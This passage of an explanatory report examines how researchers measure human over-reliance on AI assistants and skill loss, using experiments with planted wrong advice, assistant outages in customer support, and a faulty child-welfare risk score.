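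Two explanations are more likely. The comparison group had just worked through 11 problems and was warmed up, while many people in the AI group had only copied answers. Or the AI group may have stopped trying because a flat fee gave them little reason to work hard. Researchers could check the first explanation by giving participants a few warm-up problems before the test, and the second by paying for correct answers. A repeat test the next day would show whether the loss lasts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether it persists for even a few hours. By contrast, the gains in writing lasted at least a day, and those in the undergraduates' test scores lasted at least a week. Among the losses, only the chess gap has a similar follow-up.

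*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, a trial in the AEA RCT Registry, comes closer to testing atrophy because some of its participants are already skilled. Junior and expert patent associates draft and criticise patent documents with and without AI, then repeat the tasks three months later. Raters judge the quality of the documents without knowing which were produced with AI. In a second part, law firms adopt the tool in their everyday work. Even if lawyers stopped drafting altogether and forgot at the rate in the meta-analysis, detecting the loss after three months would require hundreds of participants.

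## Experiments that insert wrong advice

Withdrawing an assistant tests what people can do alone, but automation bias occurs while the assistant is running. To test for it, researchers need cases where they know the advice is wrong. Ordinary logs contain few such cases. If the insurer's assistant is right 99% of the time, a month of claims may contain only a handful of wrong recommendations, and an audit may miss some. In an experiment, researchers can choose which cases get wrong advice and know the correct answer to each.

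Choosing those cases at random also keeps the wrong advice from falling mainly on hard cases, where an assistant's own mistakes tend to occur. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. On those 76, people who saw the model's two most likely answers scored 5.3 percentage points higher than people working alone, a difference that chance could explain. This result gives no evidence that seeing the model's answers caused people's mistakes on those questions.

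Even with errors inserted at random, some people have to judge the same cases without advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, classified any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. That rule includes mistakes the trainees would have made anyway, and a study of brain scans shows how many there can be. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans, with and without AI. The table covers scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, and counts readings in which the reader rated the scan as anything other than unremarkable:

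| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's wrong mark | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| inexperienced | 11 of 30 (37%) | 23 of 30 (77%) | 40 |
| moderately experienced | 12 of 30 (40%) | 16 of 30 (53%) | 13 |
| very experienced | 11 of 30 (37%) | 11 of 30 (37%) | 0 |

The very experienced readers show no bias when we compare their readings with their own unaided readings. If we counted every match with the AI as bias, they would appear biased in more than a third of their readings.

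### A chatbot with planted errors

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people from two universities used it. Each participant did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

| Task | Planted errors | How people could catch them | Measure of over-reliance |
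|---|---|---|---|
| rank 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert | a wrong ranking | general knowledge | how much worse the ranking was than the person's unaided one |
| summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | the article | share of the errors that reached the summary |
| plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices | a web search | share of the errors that reached the itinerary |

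Only the ranking task had an unaided comparison. Participants ranked items for one scenario with the chatbot and for the other without it. Their rankings were further from the experts' when they had the chatbot, so the wrong advice did harm. It is less clear that following the advice was a bias, since participants had only common sense to weigh against a confident explanation. The article task fits the definition of automation bias better because participants had the text that contradicted the chatbot.

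The score for the article task has a different weakness. If an error is missing from a summary, the participant may have caught it or just left out that part of the article. People who wrote short summaries could therefore get a low over-reliance score without checking anything.

The task setup also encouraged reliance. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot, set time limits that were hard to meet without it, and instructed the chatbot to defend its errors when challenged.

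### From browser events to patterns

A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, highlighting, copying and pasting, as well as pauses of more than three seconds. It also recorded whether each event took place on the task page or the chatbot page. The researchers grouped these events in four steps:

1. They turned each event into 37 numbers that describe its type, time, page and details such as the length of pasted text.
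2. They cut each session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second.
3. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each window into 64 numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Windows with similar behaviour should get similar numbers.
4. They used a clustering algorithm to group similar windows, and gave every window the over-reliance score that its user had received for the whole task.

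This produced 154 clusters. The researchers kept 54 in which the scores were similar in the training data and in data they had held back, and 18 of those had unusually high or low scores. After reading the most typical sequences, they described five patterns:

| Behaviour | Task | People with high over-reliance | People with low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| copying and pasting | trip | five or six times a minute, without editing | one to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
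| reading the task page near the start | article, trip | pattern absent | scrolled and paused before doing anything else |
| returning to the chatbot | ranking | looked at its answer before each choice | read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
| editing | article | scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | made small changes at precise places |
| hesitating before a follow-up question | ranking | paused, then typed and deleted text in the chat | pattern absent |

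The hesitation pattern's association with high over-reliance is surprising because asking an AI to justify its answer looks like healthy scepticism. One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me", but this chatbot had instructions to stand by its errors. If a chatbot admitted mistakes when challenged, the same behaviour might be associated with low over-reliance.

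### Could the patterns identify over-reliant users?

Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest several warnings based on these patterns that an employer might give people while they work, but they acknowledge that they have too little data to build a predictive model. A 15-minute session yields nearly 900 windows of any given length, but neighbouring windows are almost identical, and only 60 to 70 people per task had usable logs.

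The researchers also used the held-back data to decide which clusters to keep, so an independent test of those clusters would require data from new people. They compared average scores for whole clusters, which does not show how often a warning about an individual would be right.

That could be a serious problem even if the patterns are real. Suppose the insurer finds frequent pasting in 60 percent of handlers who over-rely on the assistant and in 20 percent of those who don't. If 100 of its 1,000 handlers over-rely, a warning based on pasting would go to 60 of them and 180 of the others, so three in four warnings would be mistaken. Four of the five patterns also appeared in only one task, so the insurer could not assume any of them would carry over to claims.

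### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

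| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes from these figures that experience weakened the effect without removing it. But every image came with a suggestion, so we don't know how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images alone. Suppose the inexperienced group would have got 60 percent right and the very experienced group 75 percent. Then wrong advice lowered the inexperienced group's accuracy by about 40 points and the very experienced group's by about 30. If the unaided figures were instead 50 and 80 percent, the drops were about 30 and 35 points, and experience did not weaken the effect.

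The similar scores in the middle column don't settle this, because radiologists with different levels of skill can score similarly when the suggestion is correct. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were more likely than more experienced ones to follow suggestions that overstated the danger, but that comparison also lacks unaided ratings.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a 2026 experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms first alone, then with AI advice, and finally with advice and a heatmap of the areas the AI had focused on. The sessions were at least a month apart. The researchers secretly shifted 30 percent of the AI's ratings by one category.

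When the radiologists saw wrong advice before making a decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36 percent). When they gave their own rating first, they abandoned a correct rating for the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (34 percent). Rating first therefore seems to have given them little protection, and perhaps even less than these figures suggest, since the 36 percent can include mistakes they would have made alone. This is a reason for the insurer to test whether requiring handlers to enter a provisional verdict first works, rather than assume that it does.

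With heatmaps, the radiologists followed wrong advice that they saw first in only 18 percent of readings. But they were reading each mammogram for the third time, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. Without heatmaps, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 42 percent of readings and the most experienced in 30 percent, but each group had only two people.

In a study at the University of Nottingham, the researchers did not alter the AI's output. They used a commercial system's own mistakes but selected the images so that 28 of 60 contained one. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, describe the participants as ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read the images unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI. The results appear in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence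 reader performance on mammography*:

| Type of AI mistake | Images | Median share judged correctly, unaided | Median share judged correctly, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed a cancer | 14 | 71% | 39% |
| flagged a healthy breast | 14 | 21% | 39% |

The readers missed many more cancers when the AI did not flag them, which is consistent with errors of omission. But the AI's false alarms did not mislead them, and they judged those images better than before. The system gave each mark a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured them. On one healthy image with marks scoring between 10 and 35, the number of readers who wrongly saw a suspicious area fell from six to two.

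Alternatively, the readers may have recalled fewer women for further tests in the second round whatever the AI showed them, which would produce both changes in the table. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found the same two changes across a whole set of images. With a commercial AI system, the share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 81 to 75 percent, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67 to 86 percent. In both studies the unaided reading came first. A second unaided round would show how much of the change was due to the AI.

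A system whose mistakes mislead people can still help them overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an experiment without inserted errors, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports that 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms and that AI support raised their score for separating cancers from healthy images by 4 percent.

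### Whether reliance grows with exposure

People might become more trusting the longer they use an assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that examined this. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, so that in the first four conversations it was always right for one group, right half the time for another, and always wrong for a third. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

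| Chatbot's record | Adopted its answer, first conversation | Fourth conversation | Final conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

These figures cover only conversations in which the chatbot disagreed with the student. Over the first four conversations, reliance rose if the chatbot was always right and fell if it was not. Reliance probably rose in the final conversation because the researchers picked a question that each student had been unsure about.

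Some students would have changed an uncertain answer without any advice. A group that reconsidered the questions without the chatbot would have given a better baseline for this, but the study had no such group. The researchers instead assumed that a student with confidence c in the first answer would switch by chance with probability (1 − c)/2. Average confidence on the final question was 21 percent, which gives a baseline of about 40 percent. The always-wrong chatbot persuaded 61 percent.

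Across the experiments, the students' reliance depended on the chatbot's record only if they received feedback. With feedback, students followed a chatbot with a perfect record 67 percent of the time and one that was always wrong 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, and the difference was not statistically reliable. The insurer's handlers often work without feedback, because they may never learn that they paid a claim they should have refused.

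The conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute and took place in one session, so they cannot show what happens over months. Longer exposure might reduce reliance on good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that experts who received advice on every question became less likely to accept it, even when it would have corrected them. An AI that sometimes gave no advice seemed to prevent the decline, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.055).

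### From the experiment to everyday work

Thirty percent of the advice was wrong in the Milan experiment and in the main part of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the Nottingham experiment, the AI was wrong on 47 percent of the images. AuntMinnieEurope notes that the Milan error rate was far higher than a deployed clinical system would produce. People in these experiments therefore made more mistakes because of the AI than they would at work.

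People could accept a larger share of wrong recommendations at work than in these experiments, because the experiments' frequent errors make people wary. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

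People reacted only a little to the errors. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, but their bids fell by only 6 cents.

Participants may also suspect a trick. Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser might not always be correct, and the consent form mentioned deception. Such warnings probably make people more careful than they would be with a tool their employer had approved.

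People behave differently in a test even without a warning. Half the mammograms used by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Unaided, the radiologists detected 81 percent of the cancers, compared with 61 percent in the original screening of the same images, but they also raised many more false alarms. An unaided comparison group can separate the effect of the AI from the effect of being in a test, but the test still differs from ordinary work.

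Lower stakes could have the opposite effect. The people who planned a trip to Copenhagen were not going to travel, so a wrong admission price would not affect them. They had less reason to check it than someone about to buy a ticket.

### When checking costs more than it saves

People sometimes have good reason not to check advice. Ibrahim and colleagues describe reliance as depending on how likely people think the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake, all within limited time and attention. In the simplest case, checking is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent:

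c < p × d × L

Here c is the cost of a check, p is the probability that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check catches the error, and L is the loss from an undetected error.

Suppose a full check of a claim takes ten minutes of a handler's time, which costs the insurer £8, and catches 80 percent of errors. A wrong decision costs £600.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Expected loss prevented by a check | Cost of the check | Net effect of checking |
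|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 × 0.8 × £600 = £4.80 | £8 | −£3.20 |
| 30% | 0.30 × 0.8 × £600 = £144 | £8 | +£136 |

Checking the advice saves as much money as it costs when 1.7 percent of the advice is wrong. If only 1 percent is wrong, a handler who never checks saves the insurer £3.20 a claim, despite accepting 100 percent of the wrong advice. The same habit would look reckless in an experiment where 30 percent of the advice is wrong.

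Whether a full check is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. If 1 percent of the advice is wrong, a full check is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than £1,000. If a mistake would cost £50,000, it is worthwhile if the advice is wrong more than once in 5,000 cases. A radiologist who might miss a cancer therefore has much more reason to check than a claims handler with a small claim.

The calculation assumes that checking never leads the handler to reject good advice. At a 1 percent error rate, if checking made the handler reject one in every hundred correct recommendations, at £600 each, it would add an expected loss of £5.94 a claim. That is more than the £4.80 it saves, so checking would lose money even if it were free to do.

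None of this excuses a handler who overlooks a lapsed policy on the first page of the file. At the same hourly cost, a 15-second glance costs 20p. Even when the advice is right 99 percent of the time, a glance that catches just a tenth of the errors prevents an expected loss of 60p a claim, so it is worthwhile. Evidence of automation bias is therefore strongest when the contrary information was quick to find, as it was for the students in Skitka's experiment, who had accurate gauges in plain view.

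Handlers may also skip checks that the insurer would want. When a handler's bonus depends on speed, time spent checking reduces it, while the insurer bears the loss from a wrong payment. Changing the bonus might reduce such errors more than training handlers to be sceptical.

The insurer could run its own experiment with closed claims whose correct outcome it knows, so that nobody receives a wrong payment. It would mix these claims into the handlers' ordinary work, attach wrong advice to a random few, and have other handlers decide the same claims without advice. At a realistic error rate of 1 percent, it would need 10,000 decisions to get 100 responses to wrong advice. At 30 percent it would need only about 330, but handlers might notice that the assistant had become unreliable. A fault in a working system avoids this trade-off because staff see wrong advice on real cases without expecting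 it. This happened with a risk score used to screen child-welfare calls.

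## Outages and faults in working systems

Outages and faults can serve as natural experiments if nobody chose who was affected. An outage is useful for studying skill atrophy because it records unassisted work by people who normally rely on an assistant. A fault, in which the assistant gives wrong advice without warning, is useful for studying automation bias.

Outages and faults happen during ordinary work, so they avoid the artificial conditions of a planned experiment. Some also produce evidence that researchers could not ethically create on purpose, for example by giving child-welfare staff wrong risk scores for real families.

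### When an accident can stand in for an experiment

Suppose the insurer's assistant crashes for three hours on a Tuesday, and its handlers decide 600 claims without it. The insurer wants to compare those decisions with the ones the same handlers made before they had the assistant. Four things have to hold:

| Condition | How it could fail | What the insurer could check |
|---|---|---|
| The timing of the accident is unrelated to the cases | A storm brings a rush of claims that overloads the server, so the outage claims are harder and more hurried | The cause of the crash, and the number and type of claims during it |
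| Who loses the assistant is unrelated to skill | The crash affects only people who log in late | The affected handlers' earlier results |
| Users do not prepare for the accident or work around it | Handlers set difficult claims aside until the assistant is back | Whether the mix of claims changes just before, during and after the outage |
| Nothing else changes at the same time | The same crash slows the policy database | The work of colleagues who never had the assistant, in the same hours |

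Scheduled maintenance usually fails the third condition because handlers know when it is coming. They could finish their hardest claims the evening before.

The colleagues in the last row also let us correct for anything else that changed over the months. Suppose handlers took 20 minutes per claim before they had the assistant and 17 during the outage, while colleagues who never had it went from 20 minutes to 18 over the same dates. The handlers got 3 minutes faster and their colleagues 2, so we can attribute only 1 minute of the improvement to the assistant. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had ever had the assistant.

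The number of separate outages matters as well as the number of decisions. If 80 percent of the 600 decisions were correct, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But all 600 come from one afternoon, and an unusually difficult batch of claims that day would affect many of them at once. Six half-hour outages on different days would be better evidence than one three-hour outage, even with the same number of claims.

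A fault that produces wrong advice has to meet the same conditions. The first is the hardest to meet because software faults tend to affect particular kinds of cases, such as those with a long history or a missing field, and these may also be unusually easy or difficult for people.

### An AI assistant for customer support

The best-known outage study is part of *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which analysed about 3 million text chats by 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company and its contractors. The agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses about matters such as payroll and tax. Chats averaged about 40 minutes. An AI assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore what it offered.

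The company introduced the assistant in stages, mostly between autumn 2020 and the following winter. Every agent had to attend a three-hour training session first, and only two people ran the sessions. Managers also tried not to send a whole team at once, to avoid making customers wait. As a result, people doing the same job in the same office got the assistant at different times. In October 2020, 5 percent of the agents in an average team had it, and by January 2021 about 70 percent did.

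The staggered introduction of the assistant allowed a difference-in-differences comparison between agents who had just received it and agents who had not. With the assistant, agents resolved 0.30 more issues per hour, a gain of 15 percent on the earlier average of 1.97. Other methods designed for staggered introductions gave gains of 0.22 to 0.58, so it is more certain that the rate rose than how much it rose.

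Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, and they could have favoured those who were about to improve anyway. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date when anyone on an agent's team first got the assistant, which depends less on the individual. The estimated gain was larger, at 0.55. A small pilot in August 2020 had also randomly assigned the assistant to about half of 50 agents. The researchers could identify only the 22 who received it, so they compared them with other agents who did not yet have it and found a gain of 0.20.

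### Who gained from the assistant

The researchers graded agents on speed, the share of issues they resolved and customer satisfaction, averaged over three months. They then divided the agents into fifths according to their grade when the assistant arrived:

| Skill before the assistant | Change in issues resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| lowest fifth | +0.53 |
| second fifth | +0.32 |
| middle fifth | +0.30 |
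| fourth fifth | +0.26 |
| highest fifth | +0.02 |

The lowest fifth gained 36 percent. For the highest fifth, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.11 to +0.14, so the assistant may have helped or hindered them slightly. Newer agents also gained more. Those in their first month gained 0.71 issues per hour, compared with 0.03 for those with more than a year's experience.

Among the best agents, the share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly but reliably. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the suggestions may have distracted these agents or led them to accept adequate replies to save the effort of writing better ones. The second explanation is consistent with the best agents following more of the suggestions over the months, an increase as fast as everyone else's.

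Luck in the scores used for grading, discussed earlier, could also explain part of the decline in quality. Averaging over three months reduces this problem. The researchers also plotted the output of strong, middling and weak agents over time and found no strong sign of it. But that plot showed issues resolved per hour, not the two measures of quality that declined.

Agents who had the assistant from their first day resolved about 2.5 issues per hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The faster rate was measured with the assistant available, so the researchers used outages to test whether the agents had learned anything.

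### What happened when the assistant failed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the supplier's technical reports on the assistant's most serious failures to identify periods when many agents received no suggestions. The failures lasted from minutes to several hours, and some affected only part of the staff. An agent who logged in after a crash might have no assistant while a colleague who had logged in earlier still did, and sometimes only the agents connected to one server lost it.

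On 10 September 2020, an engineer crashed the assistant while testing how much traffic it could handle. Normally, 30 to 40 percent of chats contained no suggestions because the assistant offered none when it had too little relevant training data. That morning the figure rose to almost 100 percent. The outage is useful for research because its cause had nothing to do with the customers. However, few agents had the assistant yet, and the paper does not give the causes of the other failures. The researchers describe outages as "rare and not necessarily random".

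The setting suits a natural experiment well in one respect, because the company assigned chats to whichever agent was available. Agents couldn't pick the easy customers during an outage or leave the hard ones until the assistant came back, as the insurer's handlers might.

The researchers compared the length of chats during outages with the length of chats before agents had the assistant, adjusting for the agent, the month and the agent's time in the job. They did the same for chats when the assistant was working. The paper's appendix gives a separate estimate for each period since an agent got the assistant, and the matching chart labels the periods as weeks. The table below gives simple averages of those estimates, compared with a typical chat of 42 minutes:

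| Chats | Early (periods 0 to 5) | Later (periods 6 to 12) |
|---|---|---|
| assistant working | 4.4 minutes shorter | 3.8 minutes shorter |
| outage, all agents | 1.6 minutes shorter | 5.5 minutes shorter |
| outage, agents who followed the most suggestions at first | 3.0 minutes shorter | 6.4 minutes shorter |
| outage, agents who followed the fewest suggestions at first | 7.0 minutes longer | 3.0 minutes shorter |

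When the assistant was working, chats became shorter at once and stayed that way. During outages, none of the six early estimates for all agents is reliably different from zero, but five of the seven later ones are. We would expect this pattern if agents gradually learned from the suggestions, because new users would have had little time to learn, while agents who had used the assistant for months could remember which questions to ask.

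The estimates show that outage chats became shorter than they were before the assistant arrived, and increasingly so with exposure, which suggests a positive skilling effect on speed. If relying on the assistant had eroded the average agent's skill, these chats should have become longer with exposure.

### How far to trust the outage estimates

The estimates are imprecise, and some are hard to believe. In the later periods, agents seem to have saved more time during outages than when the assistant was working. This could be because reading suggestions takes time, but it is more likely that the chats during outages were different in some way, as the researchers acknowledge.

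One possible reason is that agents, who often handled several chats at once, took on fewer at a time during an outage. Each customer would then have had more of the agent's attention, and each chat might have finished sooner even though the agent resolved no more issues per hour. With a log of start and end times, an analyst could count how many chats each agent had open at once.

Some chats during the outages may still have had suggestions, since a failure did not necessarily affect everyone. Counting these chats as unassisted would make the gains that agents kept look larger than they were.

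The agents were also getting faster before the assistant arrived. In the outage analysis, after the usual adjustments, chats were 2.1 minutes longer ten periods before its arrival than in the last period before it. If that trend had continued, it would account for roughly 2.3 minutes of the 5.5-minute reduction in the later outage periods. Among agents who went on to follow the most suggestions, the earlier chats were 3.4 minutes longer, and their own trend would account for about 3.8 minutes of their 6.4-minute reduction. We can't tell from these data whether the trend would have levelled off without the assistant.

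The difference between agents who followed many suggestions and those who followed few is even weaker evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that people learn more by trying suggestions and seeing how customers respond. This is plausible, but agents chose how many suggestions to follow, and those keener to learn may have followed more. The estimates for agents who followed few suggestions are also very noisy. There are no usable outage chats for these agents in two of the early periods, and their first estimate has a margin of error of about 7 minutes either way.

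It is also unclear whom the researchers compared these agents with. According to a note to the results, the analysis leaves out agents who never had the assistant. But the analysis of normal periods covers 2.97 million chats, while the agents who eventually got the assistant handled only 2.06 million in total. In *The Economics of Generative AI*, an article for a general audience, Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) write that the outages suggest the system did not deskill the workforce, because users continued to outperform people who had never used it. The estimates measure how agents changed from their own earlier performance, so they support the narrower claim that users remained faster than they themselves had been.

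### Why the best agents may still have lost skill

Even if the average gain is accurate, some agents could have got worse. If four-fifths of agents finished their outage chats 6 minutes sooner than before and the best fifth took 4 minutes longer, the average would still be 4 minutes shorter. The researchers broke down the outage results by how many suggestions agents followed, but not by agents' skill before the assistant was introduced. The best agents had the most skill to lose, and they probably learned the least from the suggestions, which were based partly on their own past chats.

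Speed also doesn't measure quality, which is what declined among the best agents when they used the assistant. The company calculated the share of issues resolved monthly, so the researchers couldn't tell whether agents resolved more or fewer issues during an outage of a few hours. An agent who gave up on difficult problems would also have had shorter chats.

Customer service can become faster without solving more problems. In a field experiment with customer-service agents at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) estimates that using an AI assistant shortened chats by 4.1 percent and raised customers' ratings. It made almost no difference to the three-day retrial rate, the study's objective measure of quality.

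The outage results also may not generalise to heavier use of AI, because these agents were still practising without it. A third or more of their chats contained no suggestions even on a normal day, and agents adopted only 38 percent of the suggestions they received. An assistant that wrote every reply would leave far less unaided practice, so an outage after a year of using one could have a different result.

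The insurer could improve on this evidence by recording the correct decision for each outage claim and separating the results by how skilled the handlers were before they had the assistant.

### A fault in a child-welfare risk score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The staff who take the calls decide which ones the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a statistical tool that condenses hundreds of items from public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool estimates how likely a child is to be the subject of another call and how likely the child is to be removed from home. The worker sees the highest score for either outcome among all the children in the call.

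The tool labelled a case as a mandatory investigation if any child in it scored 18 or more for removal from home. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

Some time later the county discovered a fault. Some database queries were returning zeros when the tool calculated a score, so it could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether workers followed wrong scores. They distinguish two numbers:

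- The **shown score** is the one the worker saw at the time of the call.
- The **recalculated score** is the one the tool should have displayed. The researchers obtained it by running the same model later with corrected information. (They call it the "assessed" score.)

The recalculated score is still a prediction, so a family with a score of 19 may not need an investigation. A few of the differences between the shown and recalculated scores had an ordinary cause, such as staff later identifying a different adult as the suspected abuser. Most shown scores were close to the recalculated ones.

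The researchers left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, calls about families already under investigation, and calls without a score. That left 27,575 records from 11,802 calls. Each record concerns one child, and one call can produce several records. Because the worker makes one decision for the whole call, siblings' records are not independent.

Before looking at errors, the researchers checked that workers were using the tool, because workers who ignored the scores would not be misled by wrong ones. Among cases with a recalculated score high enough for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 percent before the tool was introduced to 71 percent afterwards. The share of all cases investigated stayed at around 45 percent.

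### Did the workers follow the wrong scores?

If workers had followed the score blindly, cases with the same shown score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was right. They did not:

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| shown score of 11 to 15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| shown score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | about 30% |
| all cases shown as mandatory | 66% |
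| cases wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence. Workers saw similar numbers on the screen but investigated the underestimated cases about twice as often, so they must have been using other information. That information seems to have been good, because when the county investigated these cases, it offered services to more than half of the families, compared with 15 percent for the other cases in the same range.

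De-Arteaga and colleagues also separately examined the cases whose recalculated score should have triggered the mandatory label. Workers investigated these cases at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low, so there is little sign of omission errors here.

The workers were well placed to catch the mistakes. They had heard the call and could open the underlying records, which were still correct even when the tool read them as zeros. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People who started the job afterwards might be less practised at reading the records, and we can't tell from the study how they would have done.

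Workers may also have had reason to distrust the tool. According to a later paper by the same researchers, the tool displayed a score of 0 for newborn babies throughout its first four months. A mistake that obvious could have taught people to check other scores.

### Why some automation bias remains possible

The 57 percent figure is lower than 66 percent, which suggests that workers recognised some of the wrong labels. But to measure automation bias, we need to know how often they would have investigated the same cases without the label. If that rate were 40 percent, the label would have caused unnecessary investigations in 17 percent of these cases, whereas a rate of 57 percent would mean the label had no effect.

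The later paper attempts this comparison. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, count each call once and adjust for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. Their breakdown of the 10,946 calls after the tool's introduction shows how lopsided the fault was:

| | Label shown | Label not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Label should have appeared | 891 | 1,958 |
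| Label should not have appeared | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault removed about 69 percent of the mandatory labels that workers should have seen but added only 41 that they should not have seen. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about missing warnings but very little about false ones. With 41 independent decisions, a rate of 57 percent would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so even its difference from 66 percent could be due to chance.

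Fogliato and colleagues estimate that a wrong label, together with the inflated score that usually came with it, would raise a 50 percent chance of investigation to about 71 percent. The p-value was 0.02, above the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01. Wrongly labelled cases that the county investigated were also less likely than similar cases to lead to services or a reopened case, as we would expect if some of those investigations were unnecessary. The researchers conclude that workers avoided omission errors but tended towards automation bias when they saw a mandatory label.

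Even a reliable effect of the label might not be automation bias. A worker who correctly judged that a case needed no investigation still had to persuade a supervisor, and some may have decided it was easier to investigate. The log would look the same if they had believed the label, but the remedy would be different, because training people to question the tool doesn't make it easier to override. The county could have distinguished the two explanations by asking workers to record their own judgement before they requested approval.

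### When the errors depend on the cases

The evidence on omission errors also has a weakness, because the fault did not occur at random. A query that wrongly returns zero can only lower a count that should have been above zero, so the fault was more likely to affect families with a recorded history. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other information about the case.

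Among cases with the same recalculated score, those that the tool had underestimated were more likely to receive services once the county investigated them. They seem to have been riskier than even the corrected score indicated, which makes the flat investigation rates less reassuring. Suppose that, with the correct scores, workers would have investigated 80 percent of the underestimated cases and 70 percent of the others. If the low scores led them to drop one in eight of the underestimated cases, they would investigate 70 percent of both groups. The rates would be flat even though the wrong scores had changed some decisions.

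That example is invented, and the data don't show that it happened. The comparison rules out workers simply following the number, but not the number having a smaller influence on them, which the extra risk in the underestimated cases could hide.

An older study of faulty advice suggests that people may resist errors in one direction more than in the other. Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on judges in Maryland, who received recommended sentences that officials had calculated by hand, sometimes wrongly. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly light but to discount those that were mistakenly heavy. A single average over all the errors would have hidden this difference, so the insurer should count wrong advice to pay separately from wrong advice to refuse.

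### Keeping the records that a fault makes useful

Before August 2016, workers decided calls without a score, so that period was an obvious place to look for cases without a label. But neither the researchers nor the county could reproduce the fault, so the researchers could calculate only the correct scores for those calls. They therefore could not identify which calls would have received a wrong mandatory label, or measure how often workers investigated those calls unprompted.

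An employer can avoid this problem by storing what the system displayed, the data it used at that moment and the software version. Suppose the insurer finds that a fault made its assistant recommend paying 200 claims that should have been refused, and that handlers paid 120 of them, or 60 percent. The insurer could run the faulty version on claims handled before the assistant was introduced and pick out those that would have received the same wrong advice. If handlers had wrongly paid 30 percent of those earlier claims, the excess rate of wrong payments is 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points.

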